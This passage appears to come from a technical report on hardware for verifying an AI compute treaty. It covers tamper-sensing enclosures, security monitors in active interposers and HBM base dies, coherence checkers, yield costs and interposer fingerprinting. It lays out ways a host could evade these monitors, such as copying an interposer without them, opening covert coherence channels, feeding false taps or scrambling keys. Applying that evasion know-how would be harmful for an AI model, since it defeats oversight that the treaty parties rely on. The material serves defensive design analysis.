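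Petrie and Aarne suggest that the enclosure's boundary could run either between the chip and its cooler or around both. A layer between the chip and cooler has to be very thin and conduct heat very well, which rules out an ordinary plastic film with a mesh printed on it. At a thickness of 25 µm and a conductivity of 0.2 W/m·K, the film would make the chip 125 °C hotter at a heat flux of 1 W/mm².

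A mesh of fine metal wires in 2 µm of oxide, made with chip-manufacturing methods, could fit and would add about 1.4 °C. If the security die is on the cooler side, the blank silicon around it could carry the mesh over the rest of the compute die, and the security die could read it directly. The bonded placement would then offer some protection to offset its thermal disadvantage. A side-by-side package could have a similar layer on top of each die but would need separate connections to the security die. In both cases, a dense mesh would block the infrared view that inspectors could otherwise use.

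An enclosure around the cooler avoids the extra layer but has to let the heat out. This is much easier with liquid than with air. Removing 1,200 watts takes about 1.7 litres of water a minute if the water warms by 10 °C, which two narrow pipes can carry. It takes about 4,000 litres of air a minute if the air warms by 15 °C, which needs large openings. For air, Petrie and Aarne propose a metal-coated foam that blocks any straight line of sight into the enclosure, with radio sensors to detect changes in its shape. For liquid, they suggest either protected pipes through the wall or a sealed loop that passes its heat to outside water at the boundary.

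This kind of enclosure suits either placement and leaves the package unchanged, but a technician can't replace a leaking pipe or dried-out thermal paste without breaking the seal. Petrie and Aarne point out that enclosing a whole tray of accelerators would be quicker to design, but that something inside would be more likely to fail, and an attacker who got through one wall would reach several accelerators. They suggest including spare accelerators so the tray can keep working after a few fail.

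## Security logic in an active interposer or base die

Security circuits can also go into the silicon that carries the compute dies. An active interposer contains transistors as well as wires, so it can check traffic between dies without a separate security die. If the interposer is a full slab, every signal that leaves the compute die has to enter it. An active interposer could also copy the traffic on a fast link by receiving each signal and resending it at full strength to two destinations. A passive interposer probably can't do this.

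In *An Interposer-Based Root of Trust*, Nabeel, Ashraf and colleagues (2019) proposed using such an interposer to police dies from suppliers the buyer doesn't trust. In a fuller journal paper, Nabeel and colleagues (2020) assume that these dies contain Trojans and run malicious software. Only making the interposer and assembling the package require a trusted site.

The 2020 paper rejects a passive interposer with a security chiplet, a design close to an in-line security die, because the chiplet would become a bottleneck and the buyer would need trusted manufacturing for both parts. The bottleneck is a serious problem for HBM traffic but matters less for traffic leaving the package, which needs only about 5.5 millimetres of die edge on Nvidia's Rubin. The manufacturing objection is also weaker than it looks, because a passive interposer has no transistors and is easier to check.

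### One request through a transaction monitor

In this design, each memory die has a transaction monitor in the interposer, between the memory and a shared bus. An address rule lets a core read or write a range of addresses. A data rule forbids a core from writing a particular value to a range. The monitor blocks any request that no rule allows.

In one simulation, several cores compute parts of a larger calculation and store their results in shared memory. Core 2 may use addresses 0x40020000 to 0x4002006C and 0x40020074 to 0x40020FFF. Core 1 stores its result in the four-byte word between these ranges, at 0x40020070.

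Suppose core 2 tries to overwrite that word. Its request enters the interposer through a port that attaches the core's number. The number is fixed in the port's circuitry, so core 2 can't send requests under another core's number. The bus carries the request to the monitor, which compares the address with core 2's two ranges and finds no match. A filter then drops the request before it reaches the memory. Core 2 receives an error message, and a trusted control processor in the interposer receives an alert. A refusal takes as long as an approval and always produces the same message, so core 2 can't determine whether the address was protected or unused.

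The address check adds no clock cycles, while a data check adds one. In another simulation, a data rule stopped a core from copying a secret key into shared memory. Because the rule matches a specific value, a malicious core could probably evade it by scrambling the key before copying it.

A treaty would need different rules, since its purpose isn't to control which core reads which memory. One rule could make a model's weights read-only on accelerators declared as running existing models, because training has to change the weights. The host could get around this by keeping a second copy of the weights in memory declared as working space. The rule would therefore also need to limit writable memory, but serving many users at once takes a lot of working space too.

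Nabeel and colleagues let the system's owner set the rules and assume that nobody attacks the hardware physically, but under a treaty the owner is the likely attacker. Petrie and Aarne propose that security hardware accept new rules only after enough pre-agreed parties have approved them.

### Coherence checkers

Transaction monitors can miss messages that break no access rule. Processor cores keep copies of shared data in their caches, and a coherence protocol keeps those copies consistent. Before a core changes shared data, the protocol may broadcast the core's request to every die so that the other cores discard their copies.

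*Coherence Attacks and Countermeasures in Interposer-Based Systems* (Chacon, Mandal and colleagues, 2021) describes a secret channel that uses these broadcasts. A program on one die writes to chosen addresses, and a Trojan on another die reads the resulting broadcasts as ones and zeros. In simulation, the channel carried about 4 million bits per second and used 0.013% of the network's bandwidth. At about 46 gigabytes a day, it is far too slow for two dies to share a large training run but fast enough to leak keys or slowly copy a model.

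Their remedy uses two kinds of coherence message checker, both in the interposer. The first kind sits where each compute die's traffic enters. It compares the sender's number, the type of message and the address with a table of permissions, and halts the system if they don't match. The second kind sits beside the memory controllers. If a die has no permission to use the memory that a broadcast refers to, this checker withholds the broadcast from that die and answers on its behalf, so the Trojan receives nothing.

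Chacon and colleagues simulated 64 cores on eight dies, with the interposer running at 250 MHz, a quarter of the cores' speed. The checkers slowed single programs by about 4% on average. The largest slowdown was 27%, for a program whose data was missing from the second-level cache 68% of the time and which therefore sent many requests through the interposer. More buffering in the network cut the average slowdown to about 2%.

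An AI accelerator also fetches most of its data from outside the compute die, so the 27% case may be a better guide than the average. However, accelerators usually keep many memory requests in progress at once, which hides some of the delay. Nobody appears to have tested the checkers on an accelerator.

### What the overheads measure

The published costs of these designs range from a sizeable increase in power to a small saving, partly because they have different baselines.

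| Source | Design | Baseline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nabeel and colleagues (2019) | Monitors in a 65 nm interposer | Same system without monitors | 20.2% more delay, 14.1% more power |
| Nabeel and colleagues (2020) | Monitors in a 90 nm interposer | Same system without monitors | 1.13% more delay, 12.95% more power |
| Chacon and colleagues | Coherence checkers | Same system without checkers | About 4% slower on average |
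| Williams and colleagues | Secured active interposer | Unsecured system on a passive interposer | 3.2% less power |
| Williams and colleagues | Active interposer holding the network and voltage regulators | Passive interposer, with those parts in the dies on top | 18.5% less total silicon |

Both papers by Nabeel and colleagues use a 64-core system based on Arm's Cortex-M0, a very small processor. Four dies hold 16 cores each, and another four hold a megabyte of memory each. In the 2020 version, the monitors increased the total area of logic cells by 9.18%, but no die had to grow because the interposer had empty space. Each monitor could store 16 address rules and 16 data rules, and each doubling of the number of rules roughly doubled most of the overheads. The monitors added much less delay than in the 2019 version, perhaps because the later design divides long signal paths into shorter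 stages.

These comparisons isolate the overhead of the security circuits. The two savings that Williams and colleagues report come from a 2020 design study of a different 64-core system, and they reflect the whole change from a passive to an active interposer. Most of the benefit comes from moving the network and voltage regulators out of the dies on top. An accelerator maker with no such parts to move would still bear the overhead of the monitors but might save nothing.

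In the same study, logic occupied only 2.68% of the interposer. This matters for manufacturing because a defect in an empty area usually does no harm.

### Making the interposer at a trusted factory

A state that can't make advanced processors may still be able to make chips at 65 or 90 nanometres. Williams and colleagues therefore think a trusted domestic factory could realistically make the interposer while the most advanced factories make the compute dies. An older process can be good enough because the long wires use a chip's thicker upper layers, which older processes can also produce. Kannan, Enright Jerger and Loh add in *Enabling Interposer-based Disintegration of Multi-core Processors* (2015) that the network would run at perhaps 1 to 2 GHz, a practical speed for many generations of transistors.

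Working hardware supports part of this case. IEEE Spectrum's *96-Core Processor Made of Chiplets* describes a prototype from the French research institute CEA-Leti that places six processor dies on an active interposer containing a network and voltage regulators. The processor dies use a 28-nanometre process and the interposer a 65-nanometre one, according to *Reimagining SoC*. Scheffler (2026) describes Occamy, an open research accelerator with two 12-nanometre compute dies and HBM on a 65-nanometre interposer. Neither design's description mentions security monitors.

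Nabeel and colleagues avoided voltage converters by running their dies and interposer at the same voltage, but a real accelerator would probably need converters on many of its connections.

Under a treaty, a "domestic" factory belongs to one side. If the verifying state made the interposer, the host would have to send all its model's data, and probably the accelerator's power, through a rival's silicon. The parties would therefore need a factory they both accepted. If the rival made only a small security die with read-only taps, it would have far less opportunity for sabotage.

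Inspection should be feasible too. At the speed Puschner and colleagues reached on their 65-nanometre chip, inspectors would need 37 days to photograph the 2.68% of a 2,700-square-millimetre interposer that contained logic. Photographing the whole interposer would take almost four years, but they could check that the rest was empty with a faster, coarser method, such as infrared imaging of loose interposers.

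### The yield cost

Filling a large interposer with transistors would be expensive, because a defect almost anywhere could ruin it. Kannan and colleagues calculated the yield, or share of working parts, for an interposer of 864 square millimetres. Their results fit a common formula:

yield = (1 + *DA* / 1.5)^(−1.5)

where *D* is the number of defects per unit area and *A* is the area in which a defect would be fatal. At 2,000 defects per square metre, *D* is 0.002 per square millimetre. For the fully active interposer, *A* works out at about 287 square millimetres, so the yield is (1 + 0.383)^(−1.5), or 61.5%. The last column of the table extends the calculation to the largest full slab that TSMC offers.

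| Share of interposer with transistors | Yield at 864 mm² | Estimated yield at 2,700 mm² |
|---|---|---|
| None (passive) | 94.1% | 83% |
| 1% | 93.9% | 83% |
| 10% | 92.4% | 79% |
| 100% | 61.5% | 31% |

Kannan and colleagues chose the defect rates to illustrate the trade-off, not to represent any factory. Gu and colleagues repeat the figures in a survey that appeared online in 2025 but seems to date from about 2016, so the survey isn't recent evidence for them.

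Treaty monitors should reduce the interposer's yield only slightly, since they would need little of its area. Testers can also reject a faulty interposer before anyone mounts expensive dies on it. Yield figures leave out the cost of the extra lithographic masks and processing steps, which Kannan and colleagues could not estimate because manufacturers publish so little data.

### Scaling up to an AI accelerator

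The Arm system carries far less memory traffic than an accelerator. A delay of 9.83 nanoseconds limits its clock to about 100 MHz, so a 32-bit connection to one memory die carries at most 0.4 GB/s. Each of Rubin's eight HBM stacks carries about 2,750 GB/s, nearly 7,000 times as much.

The checking itself could scale to Rubin's memory bandwidth. If each request moves 64 bytes, the memory handles about 344 billion requests per second. At 1 GHz, 344 checkers could keep up if each examined one request per clock cycle. Chacon and colleagues' permission tables take 128 bytes each, so giving every checker its own table would take only 44 kilobytes.

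Getting the signals in and out is harder. SemiAccurate's *What Is Marvell’s Custom HBM?* (2024) explains that each stack has 1,024 or 2,048 data lines, which have to be very short to limit power and delay. Receiving and resending all of Rubin's HBM traffic at an assumed 0.5 picojoules per bit would add 88 watts below the compute dies. HBM also has to return data a fixed number of clock cycles after the controller on the compute die sends a command, with no provision for a checker to refuse the request. Designers could add a constant delay for monitoring, but to block requests they would probably have to move the memory controller into the audited silicon.

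Traffic leaving the package is a more manageable target, because it is only a quarter as large and its protocols tolerate delay.

Large accelerators may not have a full interposer. Rubin's package probably relies on small embedded silicon links, or bridges, which *Wafer-scale Computing* (2023) describes as a cheaper alternative to a full interposer. Designers could make the bridges active, and Nabeel and colleagues suggest confining their security circuits to such a small piece of silicon. By the same formula, a 30-square-millimetre bridge filled with transistors would have a yield of 98%, so yield would hardly matter.

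Besides the bridges, the compute die connects to the polymer and copper layers around them, so some signals could leave without crossing audited silicon. Those layers can't be wired as densely as a bridge, but they could carry a slower hidden link, so inspectors would have to check their wiring too.

Like every in-line design, an active interposer can't observe calculations inside the compute die, so it would still need taps to count a training run's operations. Nabeel et al. and Chacon et al. both exclude attacks that stay within one die.

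### Base dies under accelerators

A base die is an active die with other dies stacked on it. In 2015, Kannan and colleagues, two of whom were affiliated with AMD, described active interposers as not yet economical and aimed their research at products five to eight years away. AMD's MI300X, released eight years later, has compute dies stacked on base dies that serve much the same function as an active interposer.

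If the parties could audit such a base die, it would be a good place for security logic. The compute dies above it reach the HBM and the outside world through the base die, so it could observe both kinds of traffic without an extra hop. It would also be hard to replace, because a host with diverted compute dies would need another base die with the right cache, outside connections and bonding pads, which is much harder to make than a passive interposer.

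The same complexity makes the base die hard to audit. It is large, and its cache and data network are valuable trade secrets. The maker could publish only the design of a security block inside it, as Petrie and Aarne suggest for accelerators in general, but the rest of the base die could send that block false data, so the verifying state would have another proprietary die it could not trust.

Cooling and power delivery would change little. The compute dies would stay next to the cooler, and AMD already powers its compute dies through the base dies. Security circuits would add some heat underneath, which would have to escape through the compute dies.

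### Base dies under HBM

Every HBM stack also has a base die, and memory makers are starting to let customers change it. Tom's Hardware's *Micron's HBM4E heralds a new era of customized memory for AI GPUs* reports that Micron will offer customised base dies with HBM4E, the generation after HBM4. Semiconductor Engineering's *Speeding Down Memory Lane With Custom HBM* explains that a base die made on a logic process can contain the memory controller and a UCIe link to the processor. Such a base die would solve the timing problem, because requests would arrive as messages that it could delay or refuse.

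It also offers a practical way to build the guarantee chiplet that Petrie proposes placing beneath the memory. The design needs no changes to the compute die's internal circuits, though a UCIe link would require a new memory interface. Semiconductor Engineering notes that customers have to work closely with the memory maker, so the parties would need to trust that company or inspect its work.

The base dies would observe all HBM traffic, including that of a training run on one accelerator, but not traffic that passed between on-die memory and another accelerator. Each base die would observe only its own stack, and an accelerator normally spreads its data across all its stacks, so the eight base dies on a Rubin package would have to combine their records.

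The interface affects how easily the host could bypass the monitors. If the security base die uses the standard HBM interface, it can serve accelerators from several makers, but the host can also replace the stack with an ordinary one. With a custom UCIe interface, an ordinary stack wouldn't fit. Either way, inspectors couldn't easily examine the base die in a finished package, because the memory dies cover it. The base die's heat would also have to rise through those dies, and memory loses its charge faster when hot.

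### A few taps and a separate audited die

Designers could combine traffic monitoring with a few internal taps. In a side-by-side package, the compute die lies face down, with microbumps across its surface. Tapped signals could therefore go straight down into the interposer without crossing the compute die to its edge.

The counting design described earlier needs 1,536 one-way taps. At a pitch of 40 µm, their microbumps would occupy about 2.5 square millimetres, or 0.3% of a compute die at the reticle limit. An active interposer could hold a counter beneath each processing unit and send only the totals to a separate security die. A passive interposer would have to carry all 1,536 signals to that die. In a single layer, wires 2 µm wide and 2 µm apart would form a band about 6 millimetres wide, and long wires without amplifiers are slow.

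This arrangement would provide the operation count that makes bonding attractive, without hybrid bonding or an extra layer between the compute die and the cooler. It wouldn't provide enough connections to copy bulk data from inside the compute die. It also wouldn't guarantee that the taps report accurately, a weakness that Nabeel and colleagues criticise in stacked monitors. However, the security die could at least compare the count with the memory and network traffic visible from the interposer.

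### Comparison with the two main placements

The entries in this table are inferences, since no study has compared these arrangements for treaty use.

| Arrangement | Coverage | Likely bypass | Separability | Inspection | Heat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-line die on interposer | Traffic on chosen links | New interposer without the die | High | Die is accessible from its back | Own path to the cooler |
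| Bonded die with taps | Events inside the compute die | Disabled die or false taps | Low | Requires the compute die's layout | Depends on which side it occupies |
| Active interposer | All traffic between dies, if a full slab | Copy without monitors | Medium | Easy before assembly, hard afterwards | Rises through the compute die |
| Accelerator base die | All traffic leaving the compute dies | Replacement base die, at high cost | Low | Large proprietary design | Rises through the compute die |
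| HBM base die | All HBM traffic | Ordinary HBM, if the interface is standard | Medium | Hidden under the memory | Warms the memory |
| Taps with an audited die | Chosen events and traffic | False taps, or a new interposer | Medium | Taps require the compute die's layout | Little change |

An active interposer is only moderately separable because its microbumps have to match the dies above. Its designers can work with finished dies without needing the internal layouts, but every new accelerator would need a new interposer and at least a partial audit.

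The older process also helps an attacker, who wouldn't need an advanced factory to copy the interposer. If the parties published the interposer's design, a host with a 65-nanometre factory could make a version without the monitors and mount diverted compute dies on it. That would take more work than redrawing a passive interposer, because the copy would need working routers.

Giving the interposer a way to prove its identity would help against a covert host. *InterPUF* (Tashdid, Farheen and Rahman, 2026) proposes racing signals along pairs of matching routes in an interposer with adjustable switches. Small manufacturing differences decide which signal arrives first, so the results identify the individual interposer, and a copy should produce different results.

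The method could also reveal altered wiring. The interposer sets the switches on the slower route to a faster position, one at a time, until the signal on that route arrives first. On an untouched interposer, most pairs of routes need a similar number of changes, so a pair with a rerouted wire stands out. In simulation, the circuits added 0.23% to the interposer's area. However, Tashdid and colleagues exclude dies that are malicious by design. A host openly breaking the treaty could also ignore a failed check unless the compute dies needed a licence to keep running.
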